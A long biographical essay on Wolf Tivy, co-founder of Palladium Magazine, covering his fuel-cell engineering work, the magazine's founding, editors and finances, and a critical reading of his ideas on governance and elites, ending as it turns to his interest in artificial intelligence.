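# Wolf Tivy: from engineering to editing Palladium Magazine

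## Who is Wolf Tivy, and how did an engineer come to write about government?

Wolf Tivy is a writer and editor from British Columbia who trained as a mechanical engineer. He left engineering in 2014, co-founded Palladium Magazine in 2018 and later became its editor-in-chief. By November 2026 the magazine listed him as founder and editor-at-large, a senior title that usually involves no day-to-day management. His essays are about power, how people might run societies better and, since 2023, artificial intelligence.

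Palladium is a San Francisco-based magazine about government and society, published online and in a quarterly print edition by the American Governance Foundation, a US nonprofit. The magazine calls its subject "Governance Futurism," meaning how people govern societies now and how they could. The phrase appears at the top of *Wolf Tivy*, the Palladium page that lists Tivy's essays.

Tivy explained the idea more fully in 2021, when the podcast host Will Jarvis interviewed him in *Governance Futurism with Wolf Tivy*. He said that he and his friends thought they had found some serious problems in how their society was run, but had not yet found the solutions. They wanted a magazine where they could work on them outside mainstream opinion, while also avoiding the fringe that tends to dominate the alternatives. He uses "governance" very broadly, to include forests and the level of carbon in the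 atmosphere, which he thinks people will also have to learn to govern.

Almost everything known about Tivy's career before 2018 comes from that interview and his 2022 Palladium essay *Quit Your Job*. The two accounts match in outline but differ slightly on his motives.

### Engineering and fuel cells

Tivy told Jarvis that he trained in Canada as a mechanical engineer and then worked for a while on fuel cells and "some other sort of green technology stuff". He did not name the university, the degree or any employer, and the essay is no more specific. A search found no LinkedIn profile or personal site. His own account is therefore the only source for his training, though the patent record makes it easy to believe.

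A patent, *Metal-air fuel cell* (Smedley, Tivy and colleagues, 2022), also documents Tivy's work on fuel cells. It covers a way of charging a cell that runs on metal particles and air. Patent Leaderboard's inventor index entry, *Wolf Tivy*, also lists an earlier US patent of the same title, from November 2020, and places Tivy in Vancouver.

A fuel cell turns chemical energy into electricity for as long as it has fuel. In the main version of this design, the fuel is zinc. The zinc reacts with a potassium hydroxide solution at one electrode and gives up electrons, while oxygen from the air takes up electrons at the other. According to the patent text on the database TREA, the difficulty is getting the zinc to the electrode. If the particles are packed into a dense bed, the pump has to force liquid through it at pressures that strain the cell, unless the particles are fairly coarse (above about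 200 microns on average). In a loose slurry, each particle touches the electrode only briefly, which limits the current. The inventors laid the chamber flat so that small particles settle under gravity, and put ridges on the metal surface below to catch them. The liquid then flows mostly over the top of the bed, at low pressure, while the particles stay in contact with the metal and each other.

The patent belongs to Zinc8 Energy Solutions of Vancouver, formerly ZincNyx Energy Solutions according to *Zinc air fuel cell*, a page from the Canadian clean-technology funder SDTC. MGX Minerals (2018) described ZincNyx as its wholly owned subsidiary when it announced the international application. The mining company Teck, an earlier backer, wrote in *ZincNyx Renewable Battery Development* (2015) that ZincNyx had been developing its storage system since 2012 and released a prototype in 2014. These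 dates fit the period in which Tivy would have been working as an engineer, so ZincNyx may well have employed him. But inventors named on a patent need not be employees, and Tivy has not named the company in either account.

The first filing in the European Patent Office's *METAL-AIR FUEL CELL* (2019) dates from 17 September 2015, after 2014, when Tivy says he quit. This does not contradict him, because companies often file some time after the inventive work and have to name the inventors even if they have left. The filing does not confirm the 2014 date either, which rests on his own account.

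### The turn to government

Tivy traces his interest in large questions to about the age of fifteen, when, as he joked to Jarvis, he "became sentient". Sometime between 2011 and 2013, he took up new ideas that changed his view of the world and made his earlier outlook seem naive to him. He did not name the ideas or list the problems they brought to his attention. He said the particulars did not matter because all the problems were fundamentally problems of government.

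Tivy's reasoning was roughly that engineers already know how to solve many of the problems that hold a society back. If such a problem persists, something other than a lack of technical knowledge must be keeping the solution out of use, and he came to think the cause was usually the way people run their institutions. He and his friends spent a long time considering whether to start a company, start a political movement, or just talk about the issue and hope others noticed. They decided the bottleneck was ignorance: "we actually don't know what we're doing with running a civilization". Someone would first have to work out better ways of governing, then convince whoever held power, then build the institutions to match. He thought the other problems would then get solved as a result.

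Tivy gave nuclear power as an example. When Jarvis asked whether it had frustrated him as an engineer, Tivy said it had only been in the background of his thinking. The technology works, and North America makes too little use of it. On this view, designing a better reactor will not help if society is unwilling to build the existing designs.

That argument is fair for nuclear power but weaker as a general rule, as Tivy's own former field shows. Close to 70 communities in British Columbia are off the main electricity and gas grids, and Teck explains that they typically burn diesel because wind and sun are too irregular to rely on. The company lists high cost and limited operating conditions as the obstacles to storing renewable power in batteries. Those are largely engineering problems, and the zinc patent is an attempt to solve one of them. So the barriers are both institutional and technical,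 and Tivy offers no way to tell what share each makes up. He also asserts the last step in the chain, that good government takes care of the rest, without much argument.

Tivy doubted Jarvis's suggestion that he had, more or less, simply carried an engineer's habit of design over into politics. He gave more credit to years of arguing with established philosophical ideas, including utilitarianism, and to two authors. One was the investor Peter Thiel, whose book *Zero to One* contrasts people who make definite plans for the future with people who merely expect it to turn out well. The other was Samo Burja, later Palladium's editor-in-chief, who holds that new institutions come from deliberate work by a few unusually able founders. The podcast's machine-made transcript garbles Burja's name. Studying politics had also persuaded Tivy that the people in charge shape events far more than most people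 suppose.

In his Palladium essay, Tivy wrote that while he was gathering people to talk about government, he did not know why the subject interested him. He thought of it as a vice, and a voice in his head told him it was bad for his career. This account and the one he gave Jarvis are both recollections from years later, and they can both be true, but the orderly chain of reasoning he gave Jarvis probably owes something to hindsight.

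### Vancouver, then California

Tivy left his engineering job in 2014. He wrote in Palladium that he was good at it and it had been good to him, "but it wasn't the future", and he told Jarvis that he guessed he got bored. With no settled plan, he went to the gym, pursued the ideas that seemed most interesting and important, and built a network of people who wanted to think about government without the assumptions of liberal democracy.

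The core of the network was in Vancouver. Tivy's theory is that ambitious families, tired of professional life on the East Coast or fleeing upheaval elsewhere in the world, settle in a city whose governments he considers unambitious. Their children grow up with no outlet for their own ambition, and most of them leave. A few found each other, partly over the internet. One circle of friends is little evidence for such a broad claim, and Tivy himself wondered aloud whether the argument was coming through. The circle itself is easier to believe in, since Tivy, his co-founder and the colleague who shared the editing with him in 2021 all came from Vancouver, as did, he said, many of the magazine's best writers.

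He thinks the place shaped him in two other ways. Seeing old-growth forest next to clear-cut hillsides made him something of an environmentalist. Although he is an American citizen, he did not have an American political education, so he feels fewer of the emotional commitments he sees in his American friends. That may help explain why he could write about the decline of American institutions as a problem to work on, where many Americans would feel it as a loss. But Tivy was careful to say that his criticisms of American life were his own and not a Canadian point of view.

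Little is documented about what Tivy wrote online before 2018. He told Jarvis that he had been forming and putting forward ideas since high school, but he didn't name a blog, publication or pen name, and the essay has no further details.

The network led to work when someone asked a friend of Tivy's to recommend the most ambitious, open-minded and public-spirited people he knew, and the friend introduced Tivy. According to the Palladium essay, the resulting job was "unorthodox" and would leave him free to pursue whatever he thought most important. He does not name the employer or describe the duties. He hesitated at first because he felt he had not been unemployed for long enough, and for about a year he and his collaborators debated whether they wanted to give their lives to the project. They decided to do so, moved to California from various parts of the world, and took jobs that let them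 work on it full time. It is unclear whether the unorthodox job was one of these. The magazine followed in 2018, almost exactly four years after he had quit. Tivy is the only source for the job offer, the year of debate and the move.

### The argument of "Quit Your Job"

Tivy later turned these years into general advice in "Quit Your Job", which appeared first in the magazine's fourth print issue and then online on 6 January 2022. He tells the story of his own departure only in the opening, and uses the rest of the essay to argue who should do the same.

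Tivy thinks of a life as a search for something valuable in a space too large and unfamiliar to map. In such a search, he argues, the best strategy is generally to chase whatever is new and interesting. Heading straight for a fixed goal works badly because nobody knows the space well enough to tell which direction the goal is in. His example is evolution, which explores many niches in parallel and comes upon advances that no one could have predicted.

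He calls the point a consequence of "a fairly general theorem" but does not name the theorem. The point has some merit as a rule of thumb. If the obvious measure of progress is misleading, a person who follows it gets stuck, while one who explores without it might not. But following the measure is quicker when it is a decent guide, as it is for many problems, probably including getting more current out of a zinc cell. Readers therefore need to know which kind of problem they have before they can use the advice, and working that out is often the hard part.

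Tivy argues that the narrow objectives of paid work crowd out small curiosities that might have grown into something. After a while people stop seeing the possibilities, and they need time away from work to start noticing them again. His evidence is that friends he talks into quitting are full of ideas a few months later. This is weak support, because nobody counted the ideas or checked whether they were any good, and people who let a friend talk them out of a job may already have been restless.

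From there he argues that people who can support themselves have a duty to look for answers to the large problems that existing institutions leave untouched. He thinks most people should carry on working, because ordinary work, whose "quiet dignity" he respects, is usually worth more in the short run than anything they would do alone. The search has "a high probability of failing to accomplish anything at all", so he thinks it would be unfair to make other people pay for it, and he calls it a "grave sin" for those who can pay for it themselves to refuse. He allows that a few well-designed research institutions can do something similar. This duty is part of what he means by a responsible elite. In Tivy's writing "elite" usually refers to the people who direct a society's institutions, whatever their income, but in this essay it tends to mean people with money and time to spare. He adds that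 far more people have the means than realise it, because one can explore on very little money.

The later parts of the essay are more about purpose than employment. Tivy argues that a rich person who only tends a fortune is also a servant, to the money. Someone in an ordinary job can begin without resigning, by treating the work as a duty and asking what each task is ultimately for. He thinks this will make them better at the job but, in most cases, will also show them that it isn't very important, and then they should leave. He warns them against rushing into a business solely to make money. They should first spend years in "hard leisure", following hunches until they find something worth building, and then go through periods of intense struggle to build it.

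Tivy gives two reasons to expect this to end well. One is practical. People who lose everything they own generally keep their skills and contacts, so ruin is less final than it looks. The other is faith. Tivy writes that the universe tends to provide for a vision that is beautiful and sound, and strikes down a vision that is not. This is the weakest part of the essay, because if every failure shows that the vision lacked virtue, no number of failures could count against the advice. The promise is also hard to reconcile with Tivy's much earlier remark that the man of action regards ruin as the most likely outcome.

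His own story is also weak evidence. It is one case, and he tells it because it worked. An engineer who quit in 2014, read widely for four years and founded nothing would have had less reason to write the essay. Tivy does not track everyone who quit, so he cannot show how often quitting works out. His case is also a slightly odd example of exploring at one's own expense, since he did the later part of it in paid jobs that left him free to explore. The safety net he describes is much stronger for a trained engineer than for most people. His argument still supports a narrower claim, that a society needs some people working on problems no employer has set, and that a person who can bear the loss may reasonably take the bet at odds Tivy openly admits are poor.

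Sympathetic readers also questioned who can afford to quit. Andy Matuschak, in *Quit Your Job*, wrote that the essay captured what he means when he jokingly calls himself "feral". He agreed that people often lack faith in their ideas for the good reason that the ideas have never had room to grow. He was unsure whether many more people could quit than think they can. People replying to him on Twitter had described huge practical barriers, even for some who were quite wealthy, though he had needed a lot of coaxing himself. He also concluded, as Tivy had not, that small grants covering three to twelve months look doubtful as a way to launch well-defined projects but might be a good way to let someone develop their own instincts.

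Robert Wringham edits New Escapologist, a small British magazine about escaping from work. In *The Escape of Wolf Tivy*, published there in April 2023, he praised Tivy's essay as a "classic escape story" and suggested that readers who disliked its religious language could take "God" to mean nature. Later that day he added a warning because a reader had told him that Peter Thiel finances Palladium, though neither of them cited a document for this. The same reader objected to the subscription price of $600 a year. Another reader, who was translating the essay into Chinese, found the self-appointed elite awkward and thought Tivy should encourage anyone who could manage the leap instead of looking down on the mass of working people. Wringham did not see why Tivy needed an elite at all, since many people have gone their own way and tried to solve problems large and small. The complaint is reasonable,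 but by limiting his advice to an elite, Tivy also avoids telling people without savings to resign.

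## How was Palladium founded, and what posts has Tivy held there?

Tivy founded Palladium in September 2018 with Jonah Bennett, who had spent four years reporting on national security and a short time at a think tank. The month comes from Flux's *Jonah Bennett*, an undated biography on an online magazine's site. Palladium's About page also gives the year as 2018, and Tivy gave Jarvis the same year.

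The best evidence that Palladium launched in 2018 is a tax return that Tivy signed on 1 May 2019, when the launch was still recent. In it, the magazine's publisher, the American Governance Foundation (AGF), described its work for 2018 as "Launched Palladium Magazine to report our research on governance". The return is the first in the American Governance Foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), which collects AGF's filings with the IRS, the US tax authority, for 2018 to 2023. All of this evidence probably comes from the founders, but there is no obvious reason to doubt them on the date.

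People sometimes give 2019 as the founding year instead, perhaps because the podcast and Tivy's earliest listed articles date from then. AGF also first paid salaries that year.

AGF formed in 2017, slightly before the magazine, and had no money at the start of 2018. It raised $154,036 that year and spent $12,409, nearly all of it on the launch. Tivy was president from the first return onward, working 20 hours a week without pay, while Bennett worked five as secretary and treasurer. Since AGF paid nobody a salary that year, the paid jobs that Tivy says brought the group to California must have been with someone else.

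Both men were working full time by 2019, when AGF paid Tivy $35,417 and Bennett $16,314. In 2020 Tivy earned $50,000. His 2019 pay equals eight and a half months at that salary, so he may have joined the payroll in spring 2019.

### From Bennett to Tivy

Bennett was editor-in-chief before Tivy. Flux calls him a former editor-in-chief but gives no dates, so it is only a reasonable guess that he held the post from the launch. By May 2021 Tivy held the post, and he told Jarvis that the editorial team was now himself and Ash Milton, who had worked with the founders almost from the beginning.

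Bennett was still active at the magazine in March 2020. Palladium's *Podcasts*, an archive of episodes, lists him as the interviewer in a 13 March episode about a new city in Zambia. The tax returns suggest that he left around the end of that year. AGF paid him $45,833 for 2020, eleven-twelfths of what it paid Tivy. It also listed both Bennett and Christopher Robotham as treasurer for that year, perhaps because one had replaced the other, and by the 2021 return Bennett was no longer an officer.

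If Bennett gave up the editorship when he left the payroll, Tivy took over in late 2020 or early 2021. But Bennett could have handed over the title earlier and stayed on in another role, and a month's pay could be missing for other reasons. It is certain only that the change had happened by May 2021.

### From Tivy to Burja

Palladium's masthead already listed Samo Burja, the current editor-in-chief, in that post in August 2026. A search found no announcement of the handover.

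The other end of the range is harder to fix. The podcast Other Life also introduced Tivy as editor-in-chief, in an episode that may date from January 2022. Its page carries no date, but the notes advertise the print magazine, which began in 2021. (They also link to a personal website in Tivy's name, so he had one at the time, even though a later search for one found nothing.)

AGF's accounts make it unlikely that Burja was editor in 2022. For both 2021 and 2022, AGF reported him as an unpaid director who worked one hour a week, while Tivy worked 40. One hour is too little to edit a magazine that publishes new long articles every week, unless the hours on the form leave out editorial work. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 059* (March 2022), the host introduced Burja by naming his consulting firm, Bismarck Analysis, and several research posts, but not Palladium. This is weaker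 evidence because the host did not mention Burja's seat on AGF's board either.

There is little evidence of Tivy's posts after 2022. Palladium's *Samo Burja* lists three essays by Tivy from the spring of 2024, but he could have written them without being editor. He was still president of AGF in November 2024, when he signed its return for 2023. That return lists Matthew Ellison, AGF's secretary, as the principal officer, whereas the previous two listed Tivy. Tivy might have been stepping back from daily management, or AGF's new accountant may simply have chosen to list Ellison.

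Burja therefore most likely took over the post between 2023 and August 2026. No source names anyone who held it between the two men, but the gap is long enough that someone could have.

| Date | Role or event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AGF forms | American Governance Foundation |
| September 2018 | Bennett and Tivy found Palladium | Flux for the month; Palladium and American Governance Foundation for the year |
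| 2018 to at least November 2024 | Tivy is president of AGF | American Governance Foundation |
| Dates unknown, ending by May 2021 | Bennett is editor-in-chief | Flux |
| By May 2021 | Tivy is editor-in-chief | Jarvis |
| By August 2026 | Burja is editor-in-chief and Tivy is editor-at-large | Palladium |

### Articles, print and podcast

Palladium publishes new long articles on its website each week, free and without advertising. Paying members also get the print edition and invitations to events. When Tivy appeared on Other Life, the magazine was signing up members through Patreon, a site where supporters make regular payments.

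The print edition started in 2021 with four themed issues: *Governance Futurism*, *Industrial Society*, *Modern China* and *Cultivating Elites*. "Quit Your Job" first appeared in the fourth issue, which would be *Cultivating Elites*. Palladium describes the print edition as quarterly, but it announced only three issues in 2025, after four a year from 2022 to 2024.

The podcast ran from 2019 to 2023. Apple's podcast directory has 100 episodes, and Palladium names Bennett, Tivy and Milton there as the hosts. Tivy took part in 15 of the 18 episodes released between June 2019 and March 2020. Subjects in those months included the fentanyl trade, California housing politics, and a Siberian project to restore an Ice Age ecosystem, whose director Tivy interviewed alone. Every 2019 episode had at least two of the hosts, but five of the seven released in early 2020 had only one, perhaps because the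 hosts were dividing up the work.

AGF also reports that the State Department, *Foreign Affairs*, *The Atlantic* and *The New York Times* have cited the magazine. Although Palladium set out to work outside mainstream opinion, it became a partner of Strategic Intelligence, a World Economic Forum platform, in 2021.

### Who pays for it

AGF's income has swung widely from year to year. These are the totals in its returns:

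| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $154,036 | $12,409 |
| 2019 | $82,829 | $85,939 |
| 2020 | $57,764 | $166,076 |
| 2021 | $848,763 | $339,489 |
| 2022 | $1,628,696 | $935,861 |
| 2023 | $599,088 | $1,131,123 |

Palladium nearly ran out of money in 2020. AGF ended that year with $30,206, about two months' spending. It recovered in 2021 with the help of a single gift of securities worth $292,473, about a third of that year's revenue. In 2022, one gift of cryptocurrency, valued at $792,441, made up almost half of revenue.

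Members contribute much less. Their dues came to $104,455 in 2021 and $146,290 in 2022, when they were about 9% of revenue. If every member paid $600 a year, the price a reader of New Escapologist later complained about, the 2022 figure would mean roughly 240 members, or more if some paid less. AGF spent $167,450 on printing and publications that year, so the dues probably did not cover even the print edition. Readers and philanthropic grants do support Palladium, as it says, but large gifts have brought in far more money than subscriptions.

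Tivy's salary stayed at about $50,000 from 2020 to 2022, so the extra money did not go to him. Ellison, who was executive director as well as secretary, earned $84,793 in 2022. Some of the extra money went to new projects. AGF launched the Center for Strategic Translation in 2022 to translate important Chinese political documents into English, and it also runs a programme of meetings and studies on US foreign policy. The magazine remained the largest activity, accounting for $661,497 of the $908,228 that AGF spent on its programmes in 2023.

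AGF spent about $532,000 more than it took in that year. Revenue seems to have fallen again in 2024, to $334,300, according to Impala, a site that profiles nonprofits. That figure comes from a machine-written summary and is less reliable than one from a tax return.

Palladium's latest large gift is from a backer called Pardon. In January 2026 the magazine announced that Pardon would underwrite a year of its work, starting with its twentieth print issue, *Noblesse Oblige*. The About page calls this a "major gift", without giving an amount, and thanks Pardon for helping to secure "another year" of work. That wording suggests that the magazine's future had not been entirely safe, though charities also tend to thank donors this way.

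The public copies of the filings leave out contributors' names, so they neither support nor rule out the New Escapologist reader's claim that Peter Thiel has given money. AGF reported that $30,000 of its support up to 2020 came from "disqualified persons", a tax term that covers both a charity's insiders and its substantial donors, but it did not have to identify them publicly. The claim that Thiel has funded Palladium remains unconfirmed without a document or a report from an established news outlet.

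### Bismarck Analysis

Palladium lists Burja's firm, Bismarck Analysis, among its partners and says the firm helps to manage "day-to-day operations, editorial work, and social media activity". Asimov Collective helps design the print edition, and Hemlock Printers produces it.

The arrangement with Bismarck probably began after 2022. In its IRS returns for 2021 and 2022, AGF said it had not handed management duties to an outside company or done business with a company that one of its directors controlled, although the second question excludes small transactions. For 2023, AGF reported only one independent director out of four, down from two. A director can lose that status by doing paid business with the charity, so a contract with Bismarck starting in 2023 could explain the drop, but a change in the board's membership could explain it equally well. If the firm's role and Burja's editorship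 began together, the change of editor probably also happened in 2023 or later, but nothing shows that they did.

The same person therefore edits the magazine and has an interest in the firm that helps run it. This may be an efficient way to keep a small publication going, and there is no sign of anything improper, but it gives AGF's board more to oversee. AGF's rules require directors to stay out of decisions in which they have a conflict of interest, so if Burja is still on the board, he could not vote on payments to his own firm.

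### The Foundation for Better Governance

It is unclear whether the Foundation for Better Governance ever existed, or whether Tivy had a role there. A web search for it found nothing, and Palladium names only AGF as its publisher.

The returns make it unlikely that this was an earlier name for AGF. The charity has filed under the same name since 2018, even after it moved its legal home from California to Delaware in 2021 by merging into a new corporation, and it listed no trading name in later returns. AGF also told the IRS in 2021 and 2022 that it had no related organisations, which counts against a sister foundation in those years.

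The two names are similar enough that somebody may have confused them. There may also have been a separate organization that closed early or never registered as a charity. It is unclear which explanation is correct, but AGF is the only foundation where Tivy has a documented post.

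## What did Tivy want the magazine to achieve?

Tivy wanted Palladium to work out how a better-governed society would operate, and to bring together the people who might build it. He set out three aims for the magazine in *A New Golden Age of Governance* (Tivy, 2021), a March 2021 essay that also appeared in the first print issue. Palladium should describe the political world accurately enough to guide action, offer visions of the future that people could organise around, and assemble a network of thinkers and institution-builders to put those visions into practice.

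Tivy's programme for the magazine starts from "Towards the Post-Liberal Synthesis", the Jonah Bennett article that launched it. The article is about the exhaustion of liberalism, meaning broadly the governing ideology of Western countries. Tivy wanted a successor that would keep liberalism's victories, though he did not list them. He cited falling trust in institutions, political polarisation and the handling of the coronavirus as signs of decline. China's rise also worried him, mainly for what it implied about America. He told Jarvis that people slightly overrate what the Chinese state can do, but that Americans have not faced up to how badly China's record reflects on their own system.

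### Why begin with the elite?

Tivy based his argument on the view that almost everything in society happens by design or, as he told Jarvis, "at least by implicit intention on the part of the ruling class". He said that even revolutions are very often fights within that class. He thinks elites live under many of the same illusions as everyone else, so he did not picture a hidden group controlling society from outside.

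He then argues that the present elite cannot act together. He borrows the term *asabiyyah* from Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century Tunisian scholar who used it for the group feeling that lets people rule. Ibn Khaldun held that established rulers lose this feeling over time, and outsiders who have more of it replace them. In the interview, Tivy described the loss as a change in what powerful people want. He said they ask how to rise within their society when they should ask what to use that society for.

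Better ideas alone would not fix this, because people don't come up with most of their ideas themselves. An idea needs what Tivy called "supply lines", institutions that keep passing it on. A society that wants leaders with a sense of shared responsibility has to build institutions that produce them, and he saw Palladium as an attempt to build one.

He called the first of these "seed institutions". They can be very small, as long as they work better than the institutions around them and can survive while those decay. In time they notice one another, trade ideas and start to see themselves as a movement. Established powers then try to absorb the movement. If it has real solutions and keeps its core intact, its methods become the new way of governing. Otherwise it ends up with little influence.

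The claim about elite intentions is the weakest part of this. "Implicit intention" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome, and Tivy's own account of American decline does not support it well. Asked why American government seemed to get worse from the 1970s, he mentioned the retirement of people trained before the Second World War, economic troubles that he said he did not understand very well, and a globalised labour market in which ordinary Americans lost their bargaining power. He said he had no single explanation. Some powerful people gained from these changes, but most of the changes do not seem to have been anybody's plan.

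The 2021 essay has a similar problem. Tivy writes that, of all his aims, environmental protection is closest to what elites already agree on, but that they have failed to deliver it because nobody is "powerful or savvy enough". If elites cannot get what they openly want, their intentions explain less than he told Jarvis. He could reply that powerful people shape society even when they fail to coordinate, and that is probably close to what he means. In that case, much of what happens is a side effect of their rivalry, and giving them better intentions might change less than he hopes.

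The rest of the argument does not depend on such a strong claim. Someone who thinks elites control only a modest share of events can still agree that how well they govern matters, and that ideas last longer when an institution teaches them.

### What Tivy took from Thiel and Burja

Thiel's 2014 business book *Zero to One* is based on a course he taught at Stanford, according to The New York Review of Books. It argues for making definite plans. Tivy applied that argument to whole societies, and told Jarvis that their members would have to act on such plans together. He therefore treats institutions, laws and customs as "social technology" that people can design and build.

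Tivy drew on Burja's great founder theory, which holds that a few gifted founders and the small groups around them do the building. This helps explain why he thought a small magazine and its circle could matter. But he did not want to leave the work to rare geniuses. He said that although perhaps only founders and their small networks had ever had the skill, people now had to find out how to produce it widely.

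The theory is hard to test because historians remember founders whose institutions lasted and mostly forget equally able people whose institutions failed. This makes founders look more decisive than they may have been.

Jarvis raised a different difficulty by contrasting Tivy's approach with the economist Friedrich Hayek's. Hayek argued that the knowledge a society runs on is scattered among its members, so no planner can collect it all, and that many useful arrangements develop without a designer. Tivy had already conceded part of this argument, saying that planning everything from the top does not work. He gave Brasília, Brazil's purpose-built capital, as roughly the best case and the Soviet Union as the worst. But he thought a society could still have a plan if the plan were spread among many people. He did not explain how they would keep their parts consistent, or who would notice if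 the plan was going wrong.

### The three aims

The first aim is to get better at designing institutions, which Tivy calls political engineering. He wants people to study past societies in order to copy what made them work, and eventually to surpass the founders of the United States. For example, the first print issue ran his essay alongside articles on how Lee Kuan Yew built modern Singapore, how Botswana plans its presidential successions, and how thinkers in ancient China rebuilt a theory of government as the old order broke down. Tivy puts this aim first because he thinks today's institutions could not achieve the others.

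Tivy's next goal is reindustrialisation. He thinks rich countries have stalled in their development rather than finished it and moved on to a "post-industrial" stage, and he told Jarvis he guessed that the Industrial Revolution was about 10% complete. He wants cheap nuclear power, abundant housing, high-speed transit and more factories, as well as experimental colonies on Mars and on the metallic asteroid 16 Psyche. Most of this needs no new inventions. He wants governments to remove some regulations and also to direct investment through industrial policy.

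Burja also influenced this aim. In his Palladium article "The End of Industrial Society", he argued that industry had relied on older institutions to produce capable people, and then destroyed those institutions as it grew. Tivy concluded that new factories would not last unless somebody also rebuilt the social arrangements that supported them.

The last aim is to manage the natural world actively. Tivy thinks industry has already disturbed the climate and ecosystems too much for restraint alone to save them, so people must learn to steer both. His methods range from soil restoration and urban forests to carbon capture and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). He says this work depends on industrial growth. He overstated one argument to Jarvis, saying that carbon dioxide starts to affect people's thinking at about 1,000 parts per million and that the world was "not too far off"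 that level. Outdoor air is still below half that level, though stuffy rooms often reach it.

Tivy thought people could usefully work on the three aims for two hundred years. He gave no interim targets, so it is hard to tell whether the programme is succeeding.

### Garden empires

Eighteen months later, in *The Rise of the Garden Empires*, Tivy (2022) developed the environmental aim into a theory of history. He argues that life has advanced whenever a more intelligent form of life absorbed its surroundings. Self-copying molecules began to use proteins and cell membranes. Complex cells took in bacteria, which became the parts that now release energy from food and capture sunlight. Humans, who could pass on knowledge through language, domesticated plants and animals.

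He expects human culture to do the same with the climate, ecosystems and industry. A people would come to run its land, farms and factories as a single living system, which he calls a "garden empire". One of his examples is a forest across the Sahara, fed with mined fertiliser and watered by nuclear-powered desalination plants.

Tivy also dropped any hope that the world would do this together. He argues that political unity requires members to give up their own ambitions, so they accept it only under an outside threat and separate when the threat ends. Garden empires would therefore compete, and occasionally one would conquer the Earth and break up again. He thinks this is partly fortunate, because every power eventually dies and life is safer with several of them. The editors took a gentler tone in their statement for the print issue that carried the essay, where they wrote of building cities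 in harmony with the land. Tivy warned that the transition could reduce people to "bleak semi-life" if they blundered through it.

The biology is a loose guide to politics, since we can't predict how states will behave from how cells absorbed bacteria. The atmosphere is a particular problem for the theory because rival empires share it, though each can run its own forests. A power that cools its own climate may change its neighbours' rainfall. Tivy allows that states may still manage a late and painful geoengineering scheme for the whole planet, but he doesn't say who would control it.

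### From movement to statecraft

By 2023 Tivy had changed his mind about how to begin. The 2021 essay describes seed institutions growing into a movement, but in Palladium's *Entrepreneurial Statecraft Gets the Goods* (2023) he tells readers to stay away from movements. He argues that imitators join them and reward one another for saying the right things, until they push out the people doing the work. He is just as dismissive of attempts to change "the culture", because he thinks optimism comes from great deeds rather than producing them.

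Tivy's model for the magazine is the history of rocketry. The Russian theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out the mathematics of space travel, German amateurs built engines because they wanted to fly, and Wernher von Braun later led the large organisations that took the work further. In Tivy's telling, public opinion hardly mattered, and even Walt Disney's films about space were important mainly because they reached the few officials who could fund a moon programme.

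Tivy thinks a new governing class must also form by practising. Reformers can use a crisis only if they have capable people ready, as Franklin Roosevelt had a new generation of university-trained managers. Technology founders are the closest America has to such a class, but he says they depend too heavily on contracts and shares. Courts protect a founder's right to keep stock after leaving a company, but a political project has no shares, so its members need another reason to trust each other. Tivy suggests some mixture of honour, religion, fraternal orders and party discipline.

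Tivy advises people to start by running one local institution well, then use the trust, skill and reputation they gain to take on a larger one. He notes that Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York in the twentieth century, started with a parks bureau. This is the most useful version of the programme, because people can try it without waiting for a crisis and will soon find out whether they are good at it.

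Burja seems to see more value in culture than Tivy does. In *Palladium, Intellectual Culture, and Silicon Valley*, an episode of their podcast Live Players, Torenberg and Burja discussed the magazine as a builder of intellectual and cultural community. They also talked about "functional elites", so the two editors, Burja and Tivy, agree on the need for a capable ruling class.

### Who would hold the new elite to account?

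Tivy's examples make this a pressing question. He admires Lee Kuan Yew because he "crushed his opposition" and became the sovereign. Lee's government detained opponents without trial. Moses held power for decades without winning an election, and built expressways through neighbourhoods whose residents could not stop him. Von Braun's team built the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany, and thousands of concentration camp prisoners died producing it. Tivy mentions the missile but not the prisoners. The loyalty he recommends could make matters worse, because a group that settles everything through its members' trust in each other gives outsiders nowhere to complain.

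*Power Exists* (Tivy, 2024) gives his fullest answer. It asks readers to imagine that they rule and are morally responsible for the outcome. A driver who hates traffic might start by widening the road, but as ruler of the whole city would also have to consider trains and denser housing. Palladium republished the essay in April 2024 from The Side View, a philosophy journal, so he may have written it before some of the others.

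The imagined ruler then finds that orders achieve little unless institutions cooperate, and that people on the spot know things the centre does not. Tivy fully accepts Hayek's argument here, and warns that rulers who treat local initiative as corruption end up fighting their own society. He still expects rulers to keep "rebels" suppressed.

Tivy argues that rulers have their own reasons to govern well. In his view, luxury costs little compared with what a state commands, and people tire of it. They then want larger things, such as knowledge, glory and shared achievement, which they can pursue best with a flourishing population. Rulers can therefore come to value justice on its merits, without having it imposed from outside, if philosophers teach them to see those merits.

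Tivy admits that this change of motive is the "least reliable" step in the argument. Rulers who grew bored with luxury have often looked for glory in war, which also requires a capable population. Even rulers with good motives would make honest mistakes. Tivy's own use of Hayek suggests a remedy, since rulers can learn things they do not know or would prefer not to hear through elections, courts and a free press. He does not discuss these institutions. He says political thought also needs a view of power from the outside, but he never develops one, and he treats the people who would have to live under the new elite mostly as its responsibility.

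### Palladium's politics

Palladium calls itself non-partisan, and the programme cuts across party lines by combining industrial policy and climate action with deregulation. The magazine is still far from neutral, because it was founded to replace liberalism. The conservative group American Moment reprinted Tivy's 2021 essay and introduced it as "a post-liberal path forward".

Other observers judge the magazine by the people around it. VICE described a private party Tivy hosted in San Francisco for Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writing helped shape neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy. The reporter saw "tech-right scenesters and neoreactionary acolytes" among the guests. VICE also described Palladium as "allegedly" funded by Thiel, which does not settle the claim. Hosting the party suggests that Tivy is comfortable in that circle, though it does not show that he shares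 Land's politics.

*What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, from the political scientist Henry Farrell's blog Programmable Mutter, makes a broader criticism. It argues that open inquiry and technological progress need an open society, and that wanting to escape criticism and ordinary politics is no reason to remake the world. The post criticises a wider group than Palladium, and part of it doesn't apply to Tivy, who tells technologists to stop dreaming of new cities abroad and learn to govern the ones they live in. But the point about criticism does apply to him, because a programme that depends on finding out how to govern needs people who are free to say when it has failed, and Tivy's model statesman silenced many such people.

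## How did artificial intelligence enter Tivy's work?

Tivy was interested in artificial intelligence long before he had a magazine. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, Tivy (2023) dates his serious interest to 2011, when the subject mostly attracted science fiction fans, transhumanists and a few algorithms researchers. He told Jarvis that, at about the same time, he took up the unnamed ideas that changed his view of the world, so AI may have been one of them.

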